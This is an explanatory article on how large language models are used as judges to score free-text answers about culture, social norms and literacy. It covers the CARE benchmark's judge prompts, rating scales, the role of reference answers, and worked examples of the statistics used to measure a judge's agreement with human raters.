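# Language models as judges of answers about culture, social norms and literacy: biases and the validation of judge prompts

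## Scoring free-text answers about culture with a language model

In AI research, a judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to score or compare text, usually answers that other language models wrote. Researchers use judges when a simple program can't check answers against a key. This is often the case for questions about culture, such as how to address an older colleague, what a proverb means, or whether people in a country like a certain dish, because a good answer may run to a paragraph and two good answers may share hardly any words.

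In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a dataset of 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, most of them about the cultures where people speak those languages. They tested whether training on native speakers' preferences makes models better at such questions, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to give the thousands of marks this required.

### What the judge receives and returns

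The judge prompt is the full text that researchers send to the judge model. In CARE, it contains instructions, the question, the candidate answer to be scored, a reference answer for comparison that people wrote or approved, and a rubric that lists the criteria and describes what each score means. The judge, GPT-4o, writes a short commentary and then gives a score from 1 to 10. A model's result for a culture is its average score over 150 test questions, 30 from each of five categories.

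In single-answer scoring, the judge scores one answer without seeing a rival answer. The score can take many forms. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) asks several models questions about local knowledge from Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, and has the judge return only "correct" or "incorrect". *Pearl* (2025), a dataset about Arab culture that includes images, has the judge mark correctness, coherence, detail and fluency separately from 1 to 5, and combines the marks into a weighted total. Depending on the weights, fluent and detailed prose can partly offset the marks lost for a wrong answer.

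In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two candidate answers and says which is better, or declares a tie. This takes more judgments than scoring each answer separately, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Nine models need nine scores per question but 36 comparisons. However, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warn that single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when researchers change the judge model. For cultural questions, another drawback of comparisons is that they don't show whether either answer is good, so a judge can prefer one of two answers that are both wrong about a funeral custom.

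### Five kinds of question about culture

Guo and colleagues sorted their questions by hand into five categories, following a written annotation guide. They use "literacy" to mean understanding a culture's language and literature, not the ability to read. The table gives one example of each category, all from the guide's Chinese material.

| Category | What belongs there | Example question | Core of the guide's answer |
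|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural entities | Objective facts about things specific to a culture | Where do people make the rice wine Jiafanjiu? | Zhejiang province |
| Literacy | Proverbs, idioms, slang, literary works | What does "不管三七二十一" mean? | No matter what, regardless of right or wrong |
| Commonsense | Everyday facts that locals take for granted | Do people need to bring their own toilet paper to public places in China? | Usually, especially in older public toilets |
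| Social norms | Accepted behaviour between people | Is it appropriate to address elders by their first names? | Generally not; use a title or a family term |
| Opinion | Subjective questions about cultural entities | What are the main ideas of Confucius? | Benevolence, etiquette, filial piety, social harmony |

By the guide's definitions, the rows run roughly from the most fixed answers to the least fixed. An entity question has "a unique answer", while opinion questions are "subjective, open-ended". The other categories fall in between. The literacy category includes the idiom in the table, which has a dictionary meaning, but also a question about how the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* portrays the poet Cao Zhi, on which readers can defend different views. The toilet-paper question has a true answer for a particular toilet in a particular year, but the answer for a whole country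 can only be "usually". The answer to a question about a norm depends on who is speaking to whom.

This ordering is much less reliable for individual questions. The one about Confucius counts as opinion, yet its answer is largely textbook material, and a candidate answer that left out benevolence would be incomplete. Another of CARE's opinion questions is whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, a fermented snack. The reference answer is that some do and many don't, and that the dish is most popular in certain regions. These are factual claims about a population, which a survey could check. Guo and colleagues chose such questions deliberately and left out highly controversial topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are exaggerated, because those bring out diverging personal views. A high score in this category is therefore decent evidence that a model can describe a shared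 view fairly, but weak evidence about how it handles a real dispute.

Norms differ between regions and generations, and a rule about first names that holds in one family may seem stiff in another. A single reference answer can therefore make a norm look more settled than it is. The annotation guide partly allows for this by having annotators record whether a question concerns part of a country, a whole country or more, flag answers that change over time, and rewrite answers that are too blunt. For example, one original item gave "red" as the colour of a bride's dress at a Chinese wedding. The rewritten answer says that red is traditional, but that brides also choose white, pink or blue, and some wear two dresses. Still, 2,809 of the 3,490 questions are labelled "nationwide" and only 101 concern part of a country, so for most questions one reference answer has to represent everyone in the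 country.

An answer can also be fixed without being well known. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers whether they knew the answers without looking them up. Chinese speakers said they knew the answers to 96 percent of the norm questions and all of the commonsense questions, but only half of the entity questions. Japanese speakers said they knew 17 percent of their entity answers. So human raters often depend most on the reference answer when the question has the most definite answer, and their confidence about a norm comes from having lived with it.

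### Why multiple choice and word matching fall short

Multiple-choice questions about culture are the easiest to score because a program can mark them, but the options have to reduce the topic to a few fixed statements. One item that went into CARE originally asked how Chinese people dry their wet clothes and offered "machines" or "sun". The free-text version asks whether a drying rack or balcony is more common than a dryer, and its answer covers climate, region and personal habit, which don't fit in a one-word option.

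Multiple choice also measures recognition, and a model can recognize far more correct answers than it can explain. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same questions about the Igbo people of Nigeria in multiple-choice and free-text form. On a sample of 59 questions, each in three prompt versions that varied the use of English and Igbo, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87.0 percent of the time, but only 2.3 percent of its free-text explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model in the test, picked the right option 97.2 percent of the time, and 26.0 percent of its explanations were fully correct.

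Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Guessing among four options yields 25 percent, "fully correct" is a strict standard, and a single native-speaking linguist marked all the explanations. A more generous rater would have raised the 2.3 percent, but probably not to 87. In *Afri-MCQA* (2026), which tests knowledge of African cultures with images, smaller models also did better on multiple choice (50 to 59 percent) than on open questions (9 to 24 percent).

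*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) controls for guessing better. In its multiple-choice questions, a model must pick the figure who fills a given role in one culture's mythology from ten options, each of whom fills that role in a different culture. All ten fit the topic, so a model can't succeed by looking for the one that does, and guessing yields only about 10 percent accuracy. Models averaged 67 percent when choosing and 26 percent when writing freely. The free-text score is the relevant one for people who ask a chatbot about a custom, since they don't supply ten options, though the gap can also be read as showing that free text understates what a model has stored.

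Exact matching accepts a free-text answer only if it is identical to the reference. BLEU and ROUGE are slightly more forgiving because they count shared words and phrases. BLEU measures how much of the candidate answer also occurs in the reference, and ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference occurs in the candidate. All of these methods can reject good answers and accept bad ones. "Shaoxing" is a good answer to the question about Jiafanjiu, since Shaoxing is the city in Zhejiang famous for such wine, but it shares no word with the reference. Changing "impolite" to "polite" in the reference answer on elders and first names reverses the advice, yet nearly every word still matches.

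*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often exact matching rejects correct answers, using 28 model configurations. People from 62 communities wrote the benchmark's riddles in their own languages, and native speakers marked more than half of all the model answers. Exact matching missed about 47 percent of the answers finally counted as correct. Correcting this moved Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking from fifth place to third. A scoring method also has to follow the question closely. For example, one German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so the date is 9 November, and the reference answer is *Schicksalstag*, "day of fate". Raters accepted *Schicksalstag der Deutschen* ("the Germans' day of fate"), which an exact match rejects, but turned down "9. November" because the riddle asks for a name, not a date.

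*CaLMQA* (Arora, Karpinska and colleagues, 2024) cites a series of earlier studies in which word-overlap measures failed to track human judgement of longer answers. Such studies usually measure agreement by correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. *MobQA* (2025), whose questions concern people's movements rather than culture, directly compares word-overlap measures with language-model judges on free-form answers. Two versions of ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, correlated weakly or even negatively with human ratings, while the judges' scores correlated at 0.40 to 0.60. The judges clearly did better than ROUGE, but their agreement with the human ratings was fairly modest.

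Libovický and colleagues found that word-overlap measures did surprisingly well on their questions, which they attribute to the many named entities in the answers. Their Czech and Slovak reference answers average about 20 characters and are often just the name of a person or place. Word overlap might therefore be good enough for some of CARE's entity questions. It would be a poor choice for questions about norms or opinions, where the reference answer is a paragraph with qualifications.

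### How judges came into use

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave the method its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and published the first systematic study of it. They wanted to evaluate chatbots in general. Users strongly preferred models trained on human feedback, but on standard tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, those models scored barely differently from versions without that training. The team collected human votes on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and on Chatbot Arena, a website where people question two anonymous models at once and vote for the better reply. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they and others had tried the idea before, but their study added a careful comparison with human judgments.

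The same month, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed scores from GPT-4 beside human votes in a public ranking of models. Researchers began using language models to judge answers about culture a little later. In 2024 Arora and colleagues, with questions in 23 languages, found no established automatic measure of correctness for multilingual answers. They used software only to check whether an answer was in the right language and free of endless repetition, and hired native speakers to assess quality in five languages. A year later Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge throughout. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges on answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, and all five had more difficulty grading cultural tasks than linguistic ones.

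This should not be surprising, because the 80 percent figure came from MT-bench, which has a category for the humanities and social sciences but none for customs or manners. Nobody chose its raters for their knowledge of a particular culture. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of judges' ability to find cultural errors, argues that doubts about judges are most serious for answers about culture, because a good verdict depends more on interpretation than on checkable facts.

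### What depends on the scores

The most visible use of these scores is comparing models. On CARE's Chinese questions, GPT-4o's answers averaged 8.73 and those of Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model, averaged 8.61. A judge that added half a point to every answer would not change this order, but one that added it only to a certain style of answer could easily reverse the order and mislead readers about which model knows more about China.

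Scores also shape what models learn. *FairJudge* (2026) describes preference-based training as the second main use of judges, alongside evaluation. Such training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to write answers like the better one. Guo and colleagues built their pairs from native speakers' ratings, taking the highest- and lowest-rated answer to each question. In UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset they used for comparison, GPT-4 ranks the answers. An error can do more harm in training than in a ranking of models. For example, language models often misread *laowai*, an everyday Chinese word for foreigners, as disrespectful, although Guo and colleagues describe it as typically neutral. If a judge makes the same mistake, it will mark the wrong answer as better, and the next model will learn the mistake.

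A judge can also determine which questions a test contains. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) used a judge to screen questions about Indonesian culture for a new dataset. The judge passed most of the acceptable questions, but a check by native speakers cast doubt on about 22 percent of those it passed. The scores of models later evaluated on such a test depend partly on those questions.

Researchers need to compare a judge with human raters before they rely on it, and the result can depend on the statistic they use. Correlation, which Guo and colleagues report for their judge, does not detect when one rater scores consistently higher than the other. Chance-corrected agreement measures how often two raters give the same score, beyond the matches expected by chance. Uzor and colleagues computed both for a judge that marked, on a scale from 0 to 2, how well answers suited the situation. The judge's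 correlation with their human rater, a linguist, was 0.88, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.26, even in a version that gives partial credit for near misses. The judge ranked the answers in nearly the same order as the linguist, but its marks were 0.79 points higher on average, and the two gave the same mark to just 22 percent of the answers.

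## The judge prompt: criteria, reference answer and rating scale

Guo and colleagues wrote three judge prompts for CARE's five categories: one for entities and opinion, one for social norms and commonsense, and one for literacy. The prompts have the same parts in the same order and differ mainly in their criteria and score descriptions.

### The parts of CARE's prompts

Each prompt opens by giving GPT-4o a role, "an unbiased evaluator" for entities and opinion and "a critical evaluator" with "stringent criteria" for the other categories. The criteria follow, with an instruction to comment on each. The rating scale comes next, divided into five bands from "Poor" (1–2) to "Excellent" (9–10). GPT-4o has to give its rating in a fixed format so that a program can extract the number. The question, the reference answer and the candidate answer come last.

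GPT-4o writes its commentary before the rating because a language model generates text in sequence, and each part depends on the text before it. If GPT-4o first writes that an answer confuses two festivals, this can lower the score. Commentary written after the score could only justify a rating already given.

It's less clear that this matters for newer models, which can reason before they write anything. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten such models judge whether answers to very hard exam questions were correct. Lowering the models' reasoning effort changed neither their accuracy nor the balance between overly strict and overly generous errors. But those judges could compare each answer with a verified one, which probably takes less thought than judging an answer about a custom.

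The table compares the three sets of criteria, along with the description of a middling score.

| | Entities and opinion | Norms and commonsense | Literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct and up to date | Correct by the reference answer and true to the culture in real life | Correct and appropriate to the context |
| Fullness | Depth: thorough explanation and context | Comprehensiveness: clear explanation, with nuances and exceptions | Interpretation: insightful and well supported |
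| Textual evidence | Not a criterion | Not a criterion | Refers to specific parts of the text "when necessary" |
| Relevance | No unnecessary information | Fits the specific culture, without generalizations | No unnecessary information |
| A score of 5–6 | Moderately accurate, perhaps with minor errors; adequate detail | Fairly accurate and relevant, but lacks depth | Same as for norms |

The norms prompt suits its subject best, because it asks for exceptions and penalizes generalizations. Opinion questions have the least suitable prompt. They share it with questions such as where a rice wine comes from, and none of its criteria concerns whether an answer presents different views fairly. A one-sided answer made up of true statements could lose points for depth only if GPT-4o counts one-sidedness as a lack of depth.

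The literacy prompt's score bands repeat those for norms word for word, so they mention neither interpretation nor textual evidence, and GPT-4o has to decide how many points to deduct for a missing quotation. Textual evidence makes sense for a question about a character in a novel, but an idiom such as "不管三七二十一" ("no matter what") comes with no text to analyse, and the best evidence would be an example sentence or a note on who uses the phrase. The prompt asks for textual evidence only "when necessary", so GPT-4o can ignore the criterion for slang, but it may still apply it.

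Because the prompts differ, a score of 6 does not mean the same thing in every category. GPT-4o's own answers about China averaged 9.43 on opinion and 8.06 on literacy, and some of that gap may come from the stricter literacy prompt. Comparing two models within one category avoids this problem.

The criteria also reward directness. Guo and colleagues had the same judge score the main text of the top ten Google results for each question, and kept the highest score. These scores averaged 2.69 for Chinese norms and 6.53 for literacy. The researchers say the scores were generally low because web pages often don't answer the question directly. A page could therefore describe a custom correctly and still score poorly.

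### Scoring two answers about first names

The question about addressing elders in China by their first names illustrates the criteria. According to the full reference answer, doing so is generally impolite, and people usually say "Mr.", "teacher", "Manager Wang" or "Aunt Li" instead.

Consider two invented candidate answers:

- **Thin:** "No, people generally consider it impolite."
- **Overgeneralised:** "No. Chinese people always address anyone older by a title, such as Teacher, Aunt or Manager with the surname. Respect for age is the foundation of Confucian culture, so using a first name is a serious insult in every family and workplace."

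The thin answer is accurate and relevant but not comprehensive, because it neither explains the norm nor says what to call an elder instead. The norms prompt's description of a 5–6 score, "fairly accurate and relevant but lacks depth", fits it almost perfectly. Its lack of comprehensiveness alone therefore keeps it about four points below the top score.

The overgeneralised answer is harder to score. It explains the norm and gives useful alternatives, but "always" and "every" leave no room for exceptions. The prompt explicitly warns against generalisations but doesn't specify which criterion they fall under. If GPT-4o treats the fault as a slightly imperfect fit to the context, the answer belongs in the 7–8 band and beats the thin one. If GPT-4o treats "always" as a substantial inaccuracy because the reference uses "generally", the answer falls to 3–4 and loses to the thin one.

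Guo and colleagues gave CARE's human raters a clearer rule, telling them to score an answer below 6 if it contained wrong information and otherwise to give more points for more useful detail. By that rule, the thin answer should get at least a 6. The overgeneralised answer should get less than 6 if the rater considers "always" wrong, but it may get much more if the rater takes the word as loose phrasing. None of the three judge prompts includes this cut-off.

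Guo and colleagues also print a real answer to this question, which a human rated 9. It says that using first names is often disrespectful, adds that Chinese society places great importance on etiquette and respect for elders, and lists terms such as "uncle" and "grandma". The answer makes a sweeping statement about Chinese society but qualifies the rule itself, and its examples differ from most of those in the reference. This is only a single rating, but it suggests that a native speaker can be fairly tolerant of sweeping statements about the society and of examples that differ from the reference.

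### What a single reference answer does

Guo and colleagues describe the score as measuring how well a response aligns with the human reference, but only the norms prompt mentions the reference in its criteria. The other two include it under a heading, "Golden answer" or "Reference Answer", without explaining how to use it. GPT-4o could treat it as a list of facts, as a model answer, or as one of several acceptable answers. It also has no instruction for cases where the reference conflicts with what it learned in training.

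For entity questions this probably does little harm, since the reference usually contains the one correct answer. More strangely, the demand for detail can count against an answer that matches the reference. The reference answer on the rice wine Jiafanjiu only names a province. A candidate answer that repeated it exactly would be correct but would lack the "comprehensive detail" that the 9–10 band requires. An answer that added the wine's history might score higher, unless GPT-4o treated the history as unnecessary and took points off for relevance. The annotation guide is more sensible here, as it accepts that short answers are often appropriate.

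A single reference answer is a bigger problem for opinion questions. For example, the reference answer about the main ideas of Confucius starts with benevolence, but someone could reasonably start with his ideas about government and how rulers earn loyalty through their own virtue. The judge might score that answer lower because it differs from one annotator's summary, even if a native speaker would find it just as good. A better design would include several reference answers or a list of points that a good answer could make.

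Comparing the judge with CARE's human raters can't reveal this problem, because the raters used the same standard. Guo and colleagues told them to rely on the reference answer and gave them the score bands from the entity and opinion prompt, word for word, for questions of every category. The raters did rank the answers of nine models before scoring them, while GPT-4o scores each answer alone. Still, the close match that Guo and colleagues report between GPT-4o and the raters mainly shows that GPT-4o can apply this standard much as people do. If a reference omits a regional custom, GPT-4o and the raters may both mark down an answer that describes it, and their agreement will remain high.

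Since native speakers already knew most of the norms, Guo and colleagues could have asked some raters to score those answers without the reference. This would have shown how much the reference changes people's judgment.

### Ten numbers with five descriptions

CARE's rating scale has ten scores but only five descriptions, so the prompt doesn't distinguish a 9 from a 10. This matters when models have similar scores. On Chinese questions, GPT-4o leads Qwen2.5-72B by 0.12 points. On a 150-question test, rating 18 answers 10 instead of 9 would produce that lead.

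Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested how much the choice of scale matters, though not with questions about culture. Ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each, on scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. The researchers converted all scores to the 1–7 scale and compared them with human ratings. Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average deviation from the human scores by up to 0.93 points. The two finer scales did slightly better, deviating by 0.08 points on average, against 0.15 for the coarser ones. On the −3 to 3 scale, judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this is because zero suggests "neutral" instead of a midpoint.

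More detailed prompts, with a description of each anchor score and more examples, raised agreement with people on toxicity from 0.910 to 0.941 (1 is perfect agreement). They made almost no difference on sentiment, where people agreed with each other more. If the same pattern holds for culture, careful descriptions of the scores should help most with norms and opinions, where people disagree more, and least with entities. But these effects were mostly small, with an average deviation of 0.11 points across all designs. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt or the scale.

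Another option is to tie each score to a different kind of understanding. Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VIDEONORMS*, tested whether models understand social norms in clips from American and Chinese television shows. A GPT-5 judge compared the models' explanations with evidence that human annotators had checked. An explanation that missed the relevant words or gestures got 1 or 2 points, and one that noticed them without interpreting them got 3. Only an interpretation that suited the culture and matched the human annotations could get 4 or 5. To get a top score on such a scale, an answer about first names would have to explain what a title conveys, not just list more titles.

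### Three other designs

A judge can also look only for contradictions. *CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a large set of questions about Chinese and Spanish culture. For short answers and essays, the judge receives the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer, and marks the candidate wrong if it conflicts with the cultural knowledge in the reference. The candidate can therefore use different examples and emphases from the reference, and the thin answer about first names would pass with no penalty for being short.

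The drawback is that an evasive answer such as "It depends on the family" would pass because it doesn't conflict with anything, although it gives a visitor no help. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also describe the test as whether an answer aligns with the key content of the reference, a stricter standard that this answer would fail. The two descriptions could lead to quite different scores.

A conflict test also depends heavily on the reference being right. In CultureScope, GPT-4o extracted cultural knowledge from web pages, and a language model used it to write the questions and answers. One extracted item is that binge drinking is uncommon in Spain. A judge could mark an answer about heavy weekend drinking among young Spaniards wrong for contradicting this, even if the answer was true. Human checkers found few errors in samples of the knowledge, but they mainly checked the questions for logical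 consistency between question, answer and knowledge. This doesn't show that the answer covers how people within a country differ.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, score something narrower: whether a statement of a norm is faithful to a reference norm. They trained a model to work out which norms apply to a situation, so that another model could use them when answering a user. Their judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, sees the situation, the reference norm and the generated norm. It rates faithfulness, relevance and completeness from 0 to 4, then gives a separate overall score on the same scale:

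| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Same core norm, with its important qualifications and no unsupported claims |
| 3 | Same core norm, with minor omissions or slight overgeneralisation |
| 2 | Partly correct, but misses or changes an important condition, person, action or exception |
| 1 | Same broad topic, but a substantially different or overly generic norm |
| 0 | Unrelated or contradictory |

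This rubric makes it much clearer how to score the two answers about first names, if one treats them as statements of the norm. The thin answer keeps the word "generally" and omits the alternatives, so it should get a 3, or perhaps a 4. The overgeneralised answer should get a 3 if "always" hardly changes the advice and a 2 if it removes an important exception. Its extra length should not raise its score, because the prompt includes an instruction to ignore length, style, fluency and similarity of wording.

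Ignoring wording can change which method scores best. On *Moral Stories*, a dataset of short narratives that each have a norm attached, the trained model did best on two automatic measures of textual similarity. But the judge gave a higher score to a version without this training, given a few examples in its prompt (0.852 against 0.831, after division by four). This does not prove that the judge was right, because the study's human check covered a different measure, which matches the claims in an answer to the reference norm.

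For another dataset, which draws on descriptions of customs from social media, Zhang, Li and colleagues added instructions that CARE's prompts lack. The judge must not use its own knowledge of the culture to justify claims that the reference doesn't support. It must not require the generated norm to repeat irrelevant parts of the reference, and it can declare the reference inapplicable instead of giving a low score. These instructions make the score easier to interpret as fidelity to a source, but a true statement can lose points when the source doesn't include it. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their references may omit valid alternative practices.

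When a question has no right answer, a judge can describe the values in a response instead of grading its quality. *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) did this with nine dimensions from GLOBE, a large survey of cultural values. One is power distance, the degree to which people expect and accept that power is distributed unequally. Models answered questions such as whether bonuses should depend on merit or be equal for everyone in the same role. Four judges, two American and two Chinese, rated each answer from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension, using descriptions of a high and a low score. They had no reference answer, and a higher rating did not mean a better answer.

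Karinshak and colleagues combined the judges' ratings with a formula fitted to scores that a panel of English and Chinese speakers had agreed on. GPT-4's rating received a weight of 0.619 and Claude 3 Opus's 0.433, while the Chinese models Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-72b received −0.016 and 0.014. The formula also subtracted 0.372 points from answers in Chinese. In practice, the two American models determined the result, even though the judges included models from both countries. The Chinese models may still have judged well, since a formula like this may give little weight to a judge whose ratings largely duplicate those of the others.

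On 72 answers held back from fitting, the combined scores differed from the human scores by 0.64 points on average, which is decent for a seven-point scale. The test was fairly easy, though. The 216 human-rated answers came from only 27 questions, and the researchers split these answers at random, so most of the held-back answers were to questions that also appeared in the fitting data.

This design suits a study of whether models lean towards hierarchy or equality, but it can't show whether a model knows a culture. An answer that recommends titles for elders might score high on power distance, but it would get the same score if people in that country happily used first names.

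### Judging with and without a reference

The obvious experiment is to score the same answers about culture with and without the reference answer, and compare both sets of scores with native speakers' ratings. Nobody seems to have published this experiment in 2025 or 2026. The closest studies concern other subjects and cover only part of this comparison.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examines judges that give a single answer an overall score without a reference. Each judge scored the same answers ten times, with some randomness in its output. Even the most stable judges gave an answer their most frequent score for it only 70 to 80 percent of the time. The judges also scored generously, because most answers look good in isolation, and often gave a better and a worse answer the same score. These results are a good reason to worry about dropping the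 reference, but the paper has no matching scores made with a reference, so it can't show how much one would help.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) compares two versions of a judge prompt, one with example responses that people had annotated and one without. The judges evaluated how AI agents handle private information. Every pair of judge models tested agreed more when given the annotated examples. This is encouraging, but judges given the same annotations will tend to agree even if the annotations are wrong. Unlike a reference answer, the annotations also included the labels of individual annotators. For opinion questions, these might be more useful to a judge than a single reference answer, because they show where people differ.

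Older evidence on reference answers comes from subjects with clear answers. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that reference answers reduced judging failures in mathematics and reasoning, according to Vaugrante and Hagendorff. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's own test with hard exam questions, every judge had the verified answer, and judges were right 96.5 percent of the time on average. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers treated the judges' own verdicts as correct wherever at least 90 percent of the judge designs agreed.

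Even then, the reference did not determine how strict the judges were. With detailed prompts, the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Researchers also use different methods to compare the answer with the reference. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, uses a method that scores only how close the answer is to the reference, as 0, 2 or 4. The method runs the judge twice, with the reference and the candidate answer in different orders, and averages the scores.

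For CARE, the reference answer is therefore easiest to justify on entity questions, where GPT-4o may not know the fact and many native speakers don't either. On opinion questions, a reference answer might well make scores more consistent but also narrow what counts as a good answer. Only ratings from native speakers who haven't seen the reference could separate these two effects.

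## Measuring agreement with human raters

Guo and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores on CARE with native speakers' ratings and found a Pearson correlation of 0.93. Even a correlation of 1 would not show that the scores match, because a judge that scored every answer one point higher than the native speakers did would also reach it.

Suppose a native speaker gives five answers 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 points out of 10, and a judge gives the same answers 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The judge is three points too high every time. The common statistics describe these scores very differently:

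| Statistic | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often the two scores are identical | 0% |
| Pearson's r | How closely the scores follow a straight line | 1.00 |
| Spearman's ρ | How closely the two rankings match | 1.00 |
| Kendall's τ | How many pairs of answers both raters put in the same order | 1.00 |
| Cohen's κ | Identical scores, beyond those expected by chance | −0.09 |
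| Weighted κ | Closeness of the scores, beyond chance | 0.43 |
| Krippendorff's α | Closeness of the scores, for any number of raters | 0.29 |

### Percent agreement and correlation

Percent agreement is the share of answers that both raters score identically. It treats a one-point difference the same as a nine-point difference, and it includes matches that happen by chance. If a person and a judge each call 90 percent of answers correct, they will agree on about 82 percent even if the judge chooses at random which answers to call correct.

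Pearson's correlation uses the distance of each score from that rater's own average:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the person's and the judge's scores for answer i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Adding three points to every judge score also adds three to the judge's average, so each judge score's distance from that average stays the same and r doesn't change. Doubling all of these distances, which spreads the judge's scores over twice the range, doesn't change r either.

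Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. Without ties, it simplifies to:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of answer i and n is the number of answers. It doesn't reflect the distance between scores at all. A judge that gives the two best answers 10 and 9 gets the same ρ as one that gives them 10 and 4, as long as the order of all the answers is the same.

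Kendall's correlation compares answers two at a time:

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

C is the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. On a ten-point scale many answers have tied scores, so researchers often use τ-b, which adjusts the denominator for ties. Like ρ, τ doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. It also tends to be lower than ρ for the same data, so a τ of 0.73 isn't necessarily worse than a ρ of 0.90.

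### Chance-corrected agreement

Cohen's κ (kappa) starts from percent agreement and removes the part expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = Σ pₖqₖ

The observed agreement is pₒ. The chance agreement pₑ is the sum of pₖqₖ over all scores k, where pₖ is the share of answers to which the person gives score k and qₖ is the judge's share for the same score. In the example, only the scores 5 and 6 occur in both lists, each with a share of one fifth in both, so pₑ is 2 × (1/5)² = 0.08. Since pₒ is 0, κ is slightly negative, which means that agreement is worse than chance.

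Plain κ still treats a near miss as a complete miss. Weighted κ uses a penalty that grows with the difference:

κ_w = 1 − Σwᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σwᵢⱼeᵢⱼ

The share of answers that the person scored i and the judge scored j is oᵢⱼ, the share expected by chance is eᵢⱼ, and the penalty wᵢⱼ is usually (i − j)². In the example, the average penalty is 9 and the chance penalty is 15.88, so weighted kappa is 1 − 9/15.88 = 0.43, which is surprisingly high for a judge that was three points off on every answer. The chance penalty grows as the scores vary more widely, so the same error lowers kappa less.

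Krippendorff's α (alpha) has a similar form:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same answer, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the data. For numerical scores, the disagreement is usually the squared difference. α has the advantage of working with more than two raters and with missing scores. But neither κ nor α shows whether the judge is too strict or too generous.

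Cohen's κ can be low when nearly all answers are good, even if the raters usually agree. Suppose two raters each accept 95 of 100 answers, and they agree on 92, of which both accept 91 and both reject one. Percent agreement is 92, but κ is 0.16, because chance alone would produce 90.5 percent agreement. This could easily happen with cultural questions if the candidate answers all come from strong models.

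### Working out kappa on real data

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, give enough detail to calculate κ by hand. They asked language models for advice on everyday situations in 75 countries, such as what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped birthday present. The documented norm there is not to open it right away. Two judges labelled each response aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the norm, and three people did the same for a sample.

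The researchers then compared how often people and judges called a response aligned. For the first judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B, their percentages imply these counts:

| | Judge: aligned | Judge: not aligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: aligned | 49 | 13 | 62 |
| Person: not aligned | 2 | 41 | 43 |
| Total | 51 | 54 | 105 |

The person and the judge agree on 49 + 41 = 90 of the 105 labels, so pₒ is 0.857. The chance agreement is:

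pₑ = (62/105 × 51/105) + (43/105 × 54/105) = 0.497

This gives κ = (0.857 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497), or about 0.72. The judge and the human raters disagree about 72 percent less often than they would by chance, which is decent but far from perfect.

The table also shows the direction of the disagreements, which κ doesn't measure. The judge is the stricter rater in 13 of the 15. Swapping the 13 and the 2 would make it the more generous rater without changing κ. Arif and colleagues report the direction and conclude that the alignment rates in their paper are conservative.

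The 105 labels cover only 65 responses, because all three people labelled the same 20 responses and one person labelled each of the other 45. A difficult response among the 20 therefore counts three times. Taking the majority label for these 20 responses gives 90 percent agreement (18 out of 20) and a κ of 0.80. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 70 to 97 percent.

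It's also unclear how high κ could be, because the researchers don't report how well the three people agreed with each other on these labels. A judge at 0.72 is about as good as another person if people agree with each other at 0.75, but clearly worse if they agree at 0.95. *Judge's Verdict* first calculates Pearson's correlation, then compares each judge's average κ with the average among people, which was 0.801. The judges within one standard deviation of that average had values from 0.781 to 0.816.

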